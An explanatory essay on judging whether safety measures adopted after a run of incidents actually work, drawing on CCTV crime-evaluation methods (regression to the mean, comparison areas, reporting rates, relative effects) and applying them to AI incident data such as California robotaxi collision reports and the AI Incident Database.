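# Estimating whether a safety measure adopted after incidents works: methods from CCTV research applied to AI

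## Why measures adopted after incidents are hard to judge

Closed-circuit television (CCTV) sends video from cameras to a control room or recorder instead of to the public. Councils, police forces and transport companies use it mainly to reduce crime, and researchers have been measuring whether it does so since the late 1970s. The cameras' effect is hard to measure because authorities tend to install them just after crime has risen, when it may fall back or keep rising for unrelated reasons. AI developers and regulators face the same difficulty when they change a system after a run of accidents or abuses and want to know whether the change worked.

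Suppose a town has about 200 car thefts in an ordinary year. One year the number reaches 300, the highest on record, and the council puts cameras in the car parks. The next year there are 180 thefts, and the council announces a 40 per cent fall.

The arithmetic is sound, but it measures the difference between two years, and the council wants to know what difference the cameras made. For that it would have to compare the 180 thefts with the number the town would have had in the same year with no cameras. Evaluators call this number the counterfactual: what would have happened to incidents without the measure. Nobody can observe it, because the town did install the cameras, so an evaluator has to estimate it. The council has in effect done so already, by using the previous year's count as its estimate. That would be reasonable if thefts barely moved from year to year. After a record year it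 is a poor bet. The problem is easier to see with the change split in two:

after − before = (after − counterfactual) + (counterfactual − before)

The first bracket on the right is the effect of the cameras, and the second is the change that would have happened without them. Suppose thefts would have gone back to 200 anyway. Then the cameras prevented 20 thefts, and the other 100 of the 120 fall would have happened without them. The cameras therefore cut theft by 10 per cent rather than 40.

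Something similar may have happened at the University of Surrey. Poyner (1991), in *Situational Crime Prevention in Two Parking Facilities*, studied a camera that the university mounted on a tower above its car parks and switched on in March 1986. Thefts from cars fell by two thirds, from 92 in 1985 to 31 in 1986. Tilley (1993), in *Understanding Car Parks, Crime and CCTV*, repeats those two numbers, and Phillips, in *A Review of CCTV Evaluations*, adds that there were 61 thefts in 1984. Measured from 1984, the drop is about a half, so a good part of the two-thirds drop depends on starting from the 1985 peak.

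Poyner's monthly counts are still some evidence that the camera worked. The university had improved the lighting and cut back the shrubbery in September 1985 with no visible effect, but thefts dropped sharply once the camera was running. They also dropped in a large car park that the camera did not cover. Poyner argues that guards using the system frightened thieves off the whole campus by making three arrests almost at once and three more over the next three months. That is plausible, but thefts would also have fallen in both car parks if they were returning to their normal level. Three years of figures from one university are not enough to show how much of the drop each explanation accounts for.

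### Two biases in opposite directions

The town's reason for buying the cameras makes their effect hard to estimate. Endogenous adoption means introducing a measure because of the incidents it is later judged by, or because of their causes. Alexandrie (2017), in *Surveillance cameras and crime*, states that a fair estimate requires the placement of cameras to be uncorrelated with the unobserved factors that determine crime. Endogenous adoption violates this condition. Institutions often install cameras in response to an upward trend in crime, so the placement is correlated with whatever is driving the trend. After the 2011 Stanley Cup riots, for example, the Vancouver police considered a large expansion of CCTV in the city centre. Any later count of disorder there would have been compared with a baseline that included the riots.

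Adopting a measure after a bad year can make it look more or less effective than it is. Stutzer and Zehnder (2011) pointed this out in *Is Camera Surveillance an Effective Measure of Counterterrorism?*, in a passage that Alexandrie quotes in full. If the bad year was a temporary spike, the count drops back afterwards and "might spuriously indicate a deterrence effect". This drop is called regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high count to be followed by a more ordinary one without any intervention. If the cause of the rise persists, cameras can appear alongside higher crime that they did not cause.

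The size of each error depends on the baseline. In the table below, the cameras always prevent 10 per cent of thefts. The town had 200 thefts in each of four ordinary years and then 300 in the fifth, an average of 220 a year.

| What happens to the underlying problem | Thefts next year without cameras | Thefts next year with cameras | Change from the worst year (300) | Change from the five-year average (220) |
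|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spike passes | 200 | 180 | −40% | −18% |
| The rise stops but does not reverse | 300 | 270 | −10% | +23% |
| The rise continues | 400 | 360 | +20% | +64% |

Averaging the baseline over several years guards against a freak year. In the top row, the averaged estimate still overstates the measure's effect, but by much less. In the middle row, averaging turns a correct estimate into a badly wrong one, because most of the baseline now comes from before the problem began. In the bottom row, both baselines make a useful measure look harmful. The council cannot tell from its total for the first year with cameras which row it would have been in without them.

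People's own precautions can also make a measure look effective, as *The Effects of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Priks, 2015) mentions in a footnote. When crime rises, drivers notice and lock their cars, hide their bags or park elsewhere, which reduces thefts. If the council responds to the same rise at the same time, the reduction can be wrongly attributed to the council's measure.

### What cameras are supposed to do

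A camera does not physically stop anyone from stealing a car, so it can only reduce theft by affecting what people do. It is mainly expected to deter would-be thieves, who see the camera or the sign, think they are more likely to be caught and leave the car alone. Cameras should also help the police catch offenders, either in the act or later from the recording, and offenders cannot steal cars while in custody. An operator watching live pictures can also send guards or a patrol to the right place before an incident becomes a crime. Tilley lists nine such mechanisms, some of which work through the public, as when a CCTV notice reminds drivers to lock their cars. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015, updated 2021), a summary of the research for British police, gives a similar list and adds that the reviews it is based on had not tested any of the mechanisms empirically.

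Knowing how a measure is supposed to work helps in interpreting its results. In a station car park in Lewisham, south London, local traders ran three fixed cameras and a dummy. The pictures were too poor to identify a face or a number plate, and the system led to no arrests in eighteen months. Yet recorded car crimes fell from 24 in the spring and early summer of 1990 to 6 in the same months of 1991. Tilley reasons that, if the fall was real, it must have come from what thieves believed about the cameras or from drivers taking more care. It is uncertain whether the fall was real, because the counts are small and Tilley had no figures for the rest of Lewisham to compare them with.

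### Why CCTV research is a good place to learn the methods

Few other safety measures have been evaluated as often as CCTV. Many places installed cameras and counted crime before and after. By the late 1990s, according to Phillips, the British Home Office had put £38 million into more than 585 local systems and had set aside another £170 million for the next three years. Welsh and Farrington (2002), in *Crime prevention effects of closed circuit television*, assessed 46 evaluations and accepted 22. In later reviews, the number of accepted studies grew to 44 by 2009 and 76 by 2019, according to a table in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*.

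CCTV researchers have also published their disagreements, which are as useful for studying method as their results. Phillips complains that the people who declared a system a success were very often those who had installed or commissioned it, and lists faults that the criminologists Short and Ditton found in such claims. The study periods were too short or did not account for seasonal changes, there was no untreated area for comparison, and some evaluators gave percentages without the counts behind them. The results of better studies also differed. Phillips describes research by Brown in which every type of property crime examined in Newcastle's town centre fell in areas with cameras relative to those without. In central Birmingham, Brown found that thefts from vehicles rose in areas with cameras but not in the rest of the police division.

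Some of the difficulty is practical. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that schemes often start late or in stages, and that authorities rarely introduce cameras without doing something else about crime at the same time. Surrey, for example, also changed its lighting and shrubbery. An evaluator who only compares crime before and after will credit the cameras with the combined effect of all the measures.

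### The same problem with AI systems

An AI safety measure, as the term is used here, is a change that a developer, operator or regulator makes to an AI system, or to the conditions of its use, to reduce a particular kind of harm. An incident is a single occurrence of that harm, or a near miss, that is definite enough to count. "AI safety" often refers to research on keeping very capable future systems under control, but the narrower sense used here covers the more ordinary measures that most resemble a town's cameras.

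A robotaxi company might update its fleet's driving software after several of its cars have blocked ambulances. An incident is then a case of a car blocking an emergency vehicle. A chatbot company might add a safeguard after reports that its product encouraged users to harm themselves. The safeguard detects such conversations and directs the user to a helpline, and an incident is a conversation in which the chatbot gives dangerous encouragement. A social media platform might stop its image generator from editing photographs of real people after a wave of sexualised fakes, and count the fakes that still appear.

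In each case the company acts because reports have piled up, then looks for proof in the next few months of reports that it has fixed the problem. The fakes may have been a craze that was already passing. The robotaxi fleet may be doubling, so blocked ambulances could become more frequent even if the new software is better. These two possibilities match the top and bottom rows of the council's table.

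### A ladder of designs

Criminologists have a standard way of ranking studies by how well they deal with such problems. A team at the University of Maryland used it in a 1997 report to the United States Congress on more than $4 billion of crime prevention programmes, and it is now known as the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale. Painter and Farrington, in *Evaluating Situational Crime Prevention Using a Young People's Survey*, set out its five levels with CCTV as the example. In plain words they are:

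- **Level 1.** The evaluator compares places with and without cameras at one point in time. Endogenous adoption can easily make cameras look harmful here, because authorities put them where the crime is.
- **Level 2.** The evaluator counts crime before and after in the place that got cameras, and nowhere else. The council's 40 per cent belongs at this level.
- **Level 3.** The evaluator makes the same two counts in a comparison area as well, meaning an untreated place, group or system whose change stands in for the counterfactual. Subtracting one change from the other gives what economists call a difference-in-differences.
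- **Level 4.** The evaluator follows many places with cameras and many without, and adjusts statistically for other things that influence crime.
- **Level 5.** The evaluator assigns the cameras at random.

The Maryland team set Level 3 as its minimum, and would say that a type of programme "works" only if at least two such studies found statistically significant results. Painter and Farrington observe that many British evaluations reached only Level 2. The choice of level can affect the verdict. Alexandrie cites reviews of crime prevention in general, and of public cameras in particular, in which weaker designs tended to report better results, though a review of police patrols in crime hot spots found the opposite.

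A car park in Hull illustrates what a Level 3 evaluation adds to a Level 2 one. Tilley reports that thefts of cars there fell from 27 to 3 after cameras arrived, comparing the same months a year apart. That alone is a Level 2 result. But over the same periods, thefts of cars in the city centre as a whole fell by only 6 per cent, from 430 to 406, so a general decline in car theft cannot account for much of the change. The comparison is still loose because it sets one car park against an entire city centre. Welsh and Farrington excluded studies that compared a treated area with the rest of a city because the two were not comparable.

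Farrington, Gottfredson and colleagues (2002), in *Maryland Scientific Methods Scale*, present the scale as a simple way to tell policymakers that studies differ in quality, and acknowledge that using a single scale for every kind of experimental unit is a weakness. The scale also has a more specific gap for measures adopted after incidents, because a Level 3 study can have sound before-and-after counts in both places and still suffer from endogenous adoption. Suppose a second town, alike in size and wealth, had 200 thefts in both years. The first town's fall from 300 to 180 would still look like a 40 per cent success by comparison, because only the first town had a spike to recover from. The comparison area has to resemble the treated one in its recent history of crime as well as in its streets and population.

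Random assignment avoids this problem because selection doesn't depend on last year's thefts. But Welsh and Farrington suggest, as a rule of thumb, at least 50 units in each group, which is fairly easy with individual people and very hard with town centres. In a 2017 review, Alexandrie found only two randomised experiments on cameras and crime, one in shops and one in commuter car parks. The other five studies were natural experiments, in which outside circumstances rather than the level of harm determined who received the measure.

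## Choosing what to count

All five levels of the Maryland scale start from a count of incidents, and the examples so far have assumed that count is accurate. This causes few problems for car theft, because most owners report a stolen car to claim on their insurance. For many other harms, an evaluator sees only the incidents that somebody chose to report, so the number of reports can rise even when the harm is falling.

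A count of reports is the product of three things:

reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that someone reports a harm

The number of recorded incidents depends on exposure, the rate of incidents per unit of exposure, and the share of incidents that get reported. Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. A safety measure should lower the incident rate, but exposure and reporting often change at the same time. For example, if a chatbot company adds a safeguard against dangerous answers after a run of bad press and compares incident counts from the month before and the month after, the difference may partly reflect changes in usage or reporting.

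| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 15 million | +50% |
| Dangerous answers per million conversations | 20 | 12 | −40% |
| Dangerous answers in total | 200 | 180 | −10% |
| Chance that someone reports a dangerous answer | 5% | 10% | doubled |
| Reports | 10 | 18 | +80% |

Suppose more people start using a chatbot, so the number of conversations grows by 50 per cent. Over the same period, a safeguard makes each conversation 40 per cent less likely to go wrong, and the share of dangerous answers that get reported doubles. Reports rise by 80 per cent (1.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 1.8), even though the total number of dangerous answers falls by 10 per cent (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). Someone judging the safeguard needs the 40 per cent fall in risk per conversation, while someone planning a crisis helpline may care more about the 10 per cent fall in the total.

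Dividing reports by use, the usual remedy, is not enough here. Reports per million conversations rise from 1 to 1.2, so the safeguard still appears to have failed, though less badly. The company would also have to know that the share of harms reported had doubled. That share is usually the hardest of the three terms to measure, because nobody has a list of unreported harms.

The error can also make a company's safety measure look more effective than it is. Companies that adopt a measure after an incident tend to do so when public attention is highest. If newspapers then lose interest and an incident becomes half as likely to be reported, reports fall by half with no change in the product. This drop looks just like regression to the mean, but it can happen even if the harm never spiked.

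A comparison group corrects for a change in how readily people complain only if the change affects both groups equally. If a scandal makes users of every chatbot twice as likely to complain, the doubling cancels out. It does not cancel out if the press wrote about only one company, or if that company's fix came with a new "report this answer" button.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, give the same three factors as the reason raw counts from AI incident databases cannot show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite a rise from 149 recorded incidents in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025 under the heading of accelerating harm, and take it as a sign that deployment is moving faster than safety work. They add that the figures are severe underestimates, which may well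 be true. But undercounting by a constant share would leave the growth rate unchanged, and the count grew 2.4-fold in two years. If growth in use and press attention together accounts for that rise, harm per use did not change, though total harm could still have risen substantially.

### Cameras that raise recorded crime

CCTV researchers met the reporting problem early because cameras also detect crime. An operator who sees a fight calls the police, who record an assault that the victim might never have reported. The effect is largest for offences that victims seldom report. Only about 41 per cent of violent victimisations in the United States are reported to the police, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. The Center suspects that better detection explains a marked rise in recorded assaults in more than one British town after cameras were installed. In Swansea, the police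 recorded only one in nine of the offences that led to emergency hospital treatment, according to a study covered in The Independent's *CCTV 'does not prevent street crime'*.

Suppose a town has 1,000 assaults a year and the police record 410 of them. Cameras prevent a tenth of the assaults, leaving 900, but calls from the control room raise the recorded share from 41 to 55 per cent. The police now record 495 assaults, 21 per cent more than before, even though the actual number has fallen by 10 per cent.

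Something like this may have happened in Detroit, where businesses in a scheme called Project Green Light installed cameras linked to the police. *Estimating the impact of an integrated CCTV program on crime* compares the first 87 of these businesses with 201 similar ones over two years. Reports of property crime at the camera sites rose immediately and then subsided, and over the longer run property crime and disorder fell faster there than at the comparison businesses. The study suggests that the scheme led people to report minor crimes they would not have reported before. An evaluation that covered only the first few months might have concluded that the cameras increased property crime.

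This is why evaluators like to pair police records with a victim survey, in which interviewers ask a sample of residents about crimes they experienced in the past year, including any they didn't report. If recorded assaults rise but the survey shows no increase, better detection is the more likely explanation. If both rise, assaults have probably become more common. Hospital records can provide a similar check for serious violence, because doctors treat injuries whether or not a camera recorded the assault.

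Surveys, for their part, are often too small to detect a change in crime. If one resident in ten was a victim last year, a survey of 400 people will find about 40 victims, and chance alone can shift that number by a dozen either way. A real fall of 10 per cent, or about four victims, would be too small to distinguish from chance. Surveys also cost far more than requesting police data, so most studies don't use them. The main review behind the College of Policing summary relies on police or hospital records. A second, smaller review draws on 13 English studies that also had victim surveys.

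### Testing press reports against mandatory ones

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public list of harms involving AI. Volunteers and editors build it mostly from news stories, so an event normally has to interest a journalist to be listed. For most kinds of AI, nobody can check how much this distorts the counts, because no fuller record exists. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because state law has long required companies testing them to report every collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their mileage every year.

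Abraham and colleagues used this to test the database. One of them, Sean McGregor, founded the database, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad. They took 75 incidents involving self-driving or partly self-driving vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025 from the database, and 793 collision reports from the DMV. They then aligned the two monthly series over the period both covered. They give this period as 85 months, but the dates they state for it (January 2019 to February 2025) span only 74.

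The two series are only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Because press coverage lags behind events, Abraham and colleagues also shifted the series against each other by up to six months in each direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with a two-month delay, and no shift gave a statistically significant result.

They also asked whether the database could at least support a rougher judgement. They sorted each month into one of six phases adapted from how health agencies describe epidemics, once using the database and once using the DMV reports. The phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", depended on how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, where chance alone would give 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement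 that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, is (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062.

That figure slightly understates how well the database matches the DMV series. The database held no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the phase "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV series never falls into that phase, so those months could not have matched. The two sources agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about 8 expected by chance, but this agreement is still too weak to guide policy.

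Some of the mismatch arises because the two sources cover different sets of vehicles. The database includes crashes outside California and Teslas with a human driver in charge, while the DMV reports cover neither. The study cannot separate the effect of this difference from that of journalists' choices. Either way, someone who used the database to judge a California safety rule would have relied on a series that barely followed collisions in the state. An algorithm for detecting lasting shifts in a series found five in the DMV reports and only two of those in the database. One of the three it missed in the database was in August 2023, shortly before the largest shutdown in the industry's history.

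Adjusting for mileage also changed the result, though the evidence is weaker. Abraham and colleagues had monthly figures for December 2020 to November 2024, when companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The raw count stayed flat over those four years, but incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. That is a drop of about 1.1 over the whole period, which is large compared with the average of 1.67. But the estimate is very noisy (p = 0.274), meaning that a trend at least this strong would turn up more than a quarter of the time if the true rate were constant. Abraham and colleagues take the contrast between the count and the rate as a sign that growing use, not growing danger, explains the number of incidents. The data are consistent with that interpretation but don't establish it.

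The mileage figures are also incomplete, because they come from annual reports that cover only cars running on test permits, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). When a company moved cars from testing into commercial service, their miles dropped out of the total, but journalists kept writing about those cars. The calculated rate is therefore probably too high for the later months, and the true decline may have been steeper. The DMV also warns in the notice that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

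### The Cruise suspension

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, ran one of the two largest driverless fleets in California. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise stopped operating that month. Taking every car off the road is about as strong as a safety measure can be, so any sensible count of Cruise collisions should show its effect.

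Abraham and colleagues separated the DMV reports by company and found that Cruise had been reporting six to eight collisions a month before the suspension and almost none after it. In the AI Incident Database, however, the average number of self-driving incidents was 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Because the series is so sparse, that is about two extra incidents in half a year, and the difference was not statistically significant. Neither were the results of the other 16 before-and-after tests of events and policies. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to a surge of press coverage.

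Their explanation is plausible, but the DMV figure covers only Cruise, while the database figure covers every company. Part of the increase could therefore come from other firms' cars, either because they crashed more or because reporters had started paying attention. The small rise does not show that the suspension caused more incidents, and it is not a precise measure of media bias either. The case does show that a count based on news can fail to fall when one of the largest fleets it covers nearly disappears.

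The DMV count is also easy to misread. Cruise's collisions fell because its cars stopped driving, so nobody could have measured whether they were safer per mile in November than in September. If Cruise had instead kept half the fleet running with new software, collisions might have halved even if the software was no safer. Only collisions per mile would have shown whether the software had improved.

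### Which outcome to use

Evaluators of AI measures mostly choose among five kinds of outcome.

| Outcome | What it captures well | What can move it besides safety | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media reports | New or shocking harms, at any company | Press interest | None |
| Complaints | Harms that users notice, including small ones | Publicity, or an easier complaint form | Sometimes, if the company publishes user numbers |
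| Mandatory reports | Events above a legal threshold | A changed threshold, or fear of penalties | Only if the rule asks for one |
| Company logs | Events that software can detect, reported or not | A changed detector | Yes, from the same system |
| Severity-weighted counts | How bad incidents are as well as how many | The choice of weights, or one grave case | Same as the count beneath it |

Media reports are good for learning that a harm exists. Abraham and colleagues could date Cruise's arrival on California's streets and its exit just by reading individual stories in the AI Incident Database, without counting them. Complaints come from people closer to the harm, such as drivers whose Teslas braked for no apparent reason, but people complain more once they have read that others do.

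Mandatory reporting can come close to a full count. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that American aviation authorities receive reports of 91 per cent of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. The reporting rate can't rise much from there, so a change in the count is much more likely to reflect a change in collisions. Aviation achieves this rate through many overlapping channels, so an air traffic controller may report a bird strike that the airline did not. Wei and Heim also warn against using one system for both shared learning and enforcement, because a regulator that fines companies for what they report voluntarily will soon receive fewer reports.

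Liability has a similar effect on companies' internal records. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that a plaintiff's lawyer would want a frank internal record of harms, so the companies best placed to record incidents have reason not to. Many instead keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints.

Company logs are the best data for judging whether a fix works. A chatbot company can run an automatic detector over all its conversations, or a random sample of them, and count dangerous answers that no user ever reported. It also knows how many conversations there were. But a better detector finds more dangerous answers, just as a CCTV camera can reveal crimes that nobody reported. A company that improves its detector in the same month as its safeguard will confuse the two effects unless it keeps the old detector running for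 comparison or applies the new one to stored conversations from before the change. Outsiders can rarely check any of this. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (Stanford HAI, 2025) points out that private companies hold most of the information about how deployed AI systems perform.

Simple counts treat a scraped bumper and a death as equal. Weighting by severity addresses this, but it can introduce errors of its own. Abraham and colleagues gave their 75 incidents weights of 1 for negligible, 3 for minor, 10 for substantial and 50 for severe. The unweighted count showed no trend (p = 0.775), while the weighted count suggested an upward one (p = 0.078). Just three incidents, all rated substantial, made up a sixth of the total score. The ratings came from a data field that seems to measure effects on society or national security, so neither the driver who died using Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 nor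 the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in 2018 was rated severe or even substantial. A dispute over how Tesla advertised its software was rated substantial. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend the injury scales that road safety researchers already use. An evaluator who wants to use weights should fix them before seeing the results and publish the unweighted counts as well.

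### Which reporting rules supply a denominator

California's rules for autonomous vehicles are the clearest current example of a regulator requiring both parts of an incident rate, in this case collisions and miles driven. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies must file under regulations that took effect on 28 April 2026. Companies testing vehicles report their miles monthly, and companies running a deployed service report theirs quarterly, which closes the gap in the older mileage data. All of them report collisions within five days and again in monthly returns. The first monthly reports were due on 26 August 2026 and the first quarterly ones by 30 September, so the new series is only a few months old.

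Companies must also report cars that become immobilised during driverless testing or deployment. For a robotaxi operator trying to show that its vehicles no longer block ambulances, immobilisations are a much closer measure of the harm than collisions. During testing, companies must also report hard braking. The DMV's February notice proposed to define this by physical thresholds, including a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Companies can apply such thresholds consistently using data from a car's sensors, so little depends on anyone's judgement about what to report.

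The change of rules can mislead anyone comparing collision counts over a long period. California now aligns its collision reports with a federal order, so a jump or drop in the spring of 2026 may come from the new definition.

The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required reports of certain crashes involving automated driving systems and advanced driver assistance. In a May 2026 notice about continuing the order, NHTSA describes a five-day deadline for some crashes and monthly reports for others. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a revision that took effect in June 2025 significantly eased some of the requirements. Fewer reports after that date therefore need not mean fewer crashes.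 On its data page, NHTSA also says companies sometimes reported driver-assistance systems as fully automated ones, and vice versa.

Missing mileage data was central to a dispute in 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation of the self-driving company Avride in May after identifying 16 crashes in Texas, and Avride replied that its incidents had steadily declined relative to the miles it drove, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Both statements can be true. Even a falling rate would not have shown that the software was safe, because in August Avride recalled 223 vehicles whose earlier software versions could change lanes without yielding.

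Rules for chatbots and other general-purpose AI give an evaluator much less data. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union had adopted incident-reporting mandates for such systems as of July 2025. California has since adopted one in a law known as SB 53. McGregor notes that the EU's AI Act and SB 53 both cover only the most serious cases, and that the infrastructure to collect and analyse such reports at scale does not yet exist. A threshold that high yields too few events to show whether a safeguard reduced an everyday harm by a third, though it may suit a regulator watching for catastrophes.

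The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes into more detail about what a report should contain, and gives companies between 2 and 15 days to file, depending on severity. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists the contents as the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective action. The list doesn't include the number of people using the system, so a regulator could learn a great deal about each incident and still be unable to calculate an incident rate.

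Voluntary publications do not fill the gap. The institute surveyed the leading American developers in late 2025 and found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Several of them did publish reports of misuse they had stopped, and Anthropic gave the number of accounts it had banned. The number of bans, like the number of arrests, depends on how hard someone is looking. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and set out a path to federal reporting. McGregor expects its terms and thresholds to be politically difficult.

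## Comparing places with and without cameras

Even with a reliable count, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the cameras. Most CCTV studies do this with a controlled before-and-after design, which is Level 3 on the Maryland scale. This design assumes that, without cameras, crime would have changed by the same proportion in the treated area and the comparison area.

| | Year before | Year after |
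|---|---|---|
| Area with cameras | a = 400 | b = 300 |
| Comparison area | c = 400 | d = 380 |

Crime in the comparison area fell by 5 per cent. A 5 per cent fall in the treated area would have left it with 380 crimes, but it had only 300. The estimated counterfactual is therefore 380, and the cameras seem to have prevented 80 crimes. Dividing the counterfactual by the actual count gives the relative effect:

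relative effect = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = (400 × 380) ÷ (300 × 400) = 1.27

A relative effect of 1 means that crime changed by the same proportion in both areas, and anything above 1 means that the area with cameras did better. Dividing 1 by the relative effect gives the crimes in the area with cameras as a share of the number expected. For a relative effect of 1.27, that share is 0.79, so the area had 21 per cent fewer crimes than expected, not 27 per cent.

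Subtracting one change from the other also gives 80 fewer crimes here, because both areas started with 400. Subtraction can be badly misleading when the areas differ in size. If crimes in the comparison area had fallen from 4,000 to 3,800, the fall would still be 5 per cent and the relative effect still 1.27. But subtracting that area's fall of 200 from the camera area's fall of 100 would suggest that the cameras had added 100 crimes.

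Ratios can make an effect look impressive when the counts are small. The criminologist Andrew Wheeler gives an example in which crime falls from 50 to 30 in the treated area and from 60 to 55 in the comparison area. Relative to the comparison area, that is a reduction of about 35 per cent, but only about 15 crimes, which could well be due to chance.

### How much could be chance

Crime counts vary from year to year even where nothing has changed. If crimes happen independently and at a steady rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. A place that averages 400 crimes a year then has a standard deviation of 20 (the square root of 400), so its count should fall between 380 and 420 in about two years out of three.

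As a share of the count, that standard deviation is 20 ÷ 400, and its square is 1/400. The same reasoning gives 1/b, 1/c and 1/d for the other three counts. Taking the natural logarithm of the relative effect turns multiplication and division into addition and subtraction, and the variances of independent quantities add up. This gives the formula that most CCTV studies have used:

variance of ln(relative effect) = 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d

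In the example the variance is 0.011, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.105. The logarithm of 1.27 is 0.236. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back from logarithms, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 1.03 to 1.56, or a reduction of between 3 and 36 per cent. The interval excludes 1, so an evaluator would call the result statistically significant.

The formula is valid only if crimes are independent of one another. If every offender instead commits two crimes, a place with 400 crimes has only 200 independent events, and the variance of its count is 800, twice the mean. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, and variation beyond that is called overdispersion.

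Doubling the variance in the example leaves the estimate at 1.27 but widens the interval to about 0.95 to 1.69. That range is consistent with anything from a 41 per cent cut in crime to a 6 per cent rise, relative to the comparison area. The result stops being significant once the variance is a third larger than the Poisson formula assumes.

### Choosing a comparison area

The confidence interval accounts for chance but not for a badly chosen comparison area. The design assumes parallel trends, meaning that crime in both areas would have changed in the same way without the cameras. Nobody can observe this directly, so evaluators look for a comparison area where the causes of crime are similar to those in the area with cameras.

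In *Assessing the impact of CCTV*, Gill and Spriggs (2005) evaluated 13 English CCTV schemes for the Home Office, which had paid for 352 in the same funding round. The 13 included housing estates, town centres, a hospital and a group of railway car parks. Home Office officials chose them, partly for the quality of their data, so they are not a random sample.

For each scheme, Gill and Spriggs wanted a comparison area with a similar population, layout and crime problem, and with either no cameras or a system that was not changing. They found a suitable area for only seven projects. Some city centres had no equivalent, and nearly every town centre and hospital was expanding its camera system at the time. For the other projects, they used the surrounding police division instead or, for the car parks, national figures for vehicle crime on railway property.

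A police division is a convenient comparison because the same force records the crimes under the same rules. But it is much larger than the treated area and contains very different neighbourhoods. It also includes the treated area, so any effect of the cameras also changes the comparison figures. In *The effects of closed-circuit television on crime*, Farrington, Gill and colleagues (2007) re-analysed the same schemes and subtracted the treated areas' crimes from the divisional totals, but still considered divisions unsatisfactory.

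Wheeler, in *Weekly Error Bar Chart in Tableau*, argues that the rest of a city can serve as the comparison as long as its trend is parallel. Gill and Spriggs have some evidence for this view. In some places, crime in the police division followed the treated area's trend more closely than crime in the hand-picked comparison area did. On the Eastcap estate, the relative effect was 1.03 against the comparison area and 0.90 against the division. They saw little difference between the two figures, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily, but the first suggests that the cameras helped slightly and the second that they did slight harm.

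The choice of comparison area mattered more in a scheme called Borough. Recorded crime there rose by 73 per cent, from 257 to 444, after the council began moving eight cameras around trouble spots. Crime in the rest of the division rose by 8 per cent, which gives a relative effect of 0.63, far outside what chance would produce. Crime in the streets around the camera sites rose by 38 per cent, which gives a relative effect of 0.80 that is not statistically significant. Something else was probably raising crime in that part of the division, and a comparison with the whole division would attribute that increase to the cameras. Neighbouring streets are an imperfect comparison too, since cameras may push crime into them.

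A change in the comparison area alone can also produce a misleading result. On the Dual estate, crime rose by only 4 per cent after the cameras arrived, from 799 to 834. The relative effect was 0.78, and just significant, because crime in the comparison area fell by 19 per cent. The cameras covered 9 per cent of the estate, so they probably had little effect on crime either way. A police operation or a few arrests in the comparison area would be enough to explain the result. Evaluators therefore need to know what else happened in both areas.

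### What the English evaluation found

In most cases, Gill and Spriggs compared police records from the 12 months before each scheme with those from the 12 months after it. Crime fell in six of the 13 areas and rose in seven. In South City, one of the six, crime fell by 10 per cent while the division's fell by 12, although their summary describes all six falls as relatively substantial compared with the comparison areas. Seven areas had a relative effect above 1, meaning they did better than their comparison areas, including two where crime rose more slowly. The other six did worse, so the split is close to what chance alone would produce.

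Only two of the reductions were statistically significant. One was in Hawkeye, a scheme in railway car parks, where vehicle crime fell by 73 per cent, from 794 to 214, compared with a 10 per cent fall nationally. The relative effect was 3.34, which would remain significant after any plausible allowance for overdispersion. Gill and Spriggs credit the cameras, because crime fell as the cameras came into use and most repairs to fences and security came later. Farrington and colleagues say that lighting, fencing and other security may have contributed.

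The other was in City Outskirts, a deprived area at the edge of a Midlands city. Crime there fell by 28 per cent, from 1,526 to 1,098, while it rose by 4 per cent in the rest of the division. Gill and Spriggs doubted that the cameras were responsible. Recorded crime had jumped in the previous year, around the time new counting rules took effect, so some of the fall may be regression to the mean. The area also got better street lighting just as crime dropped.

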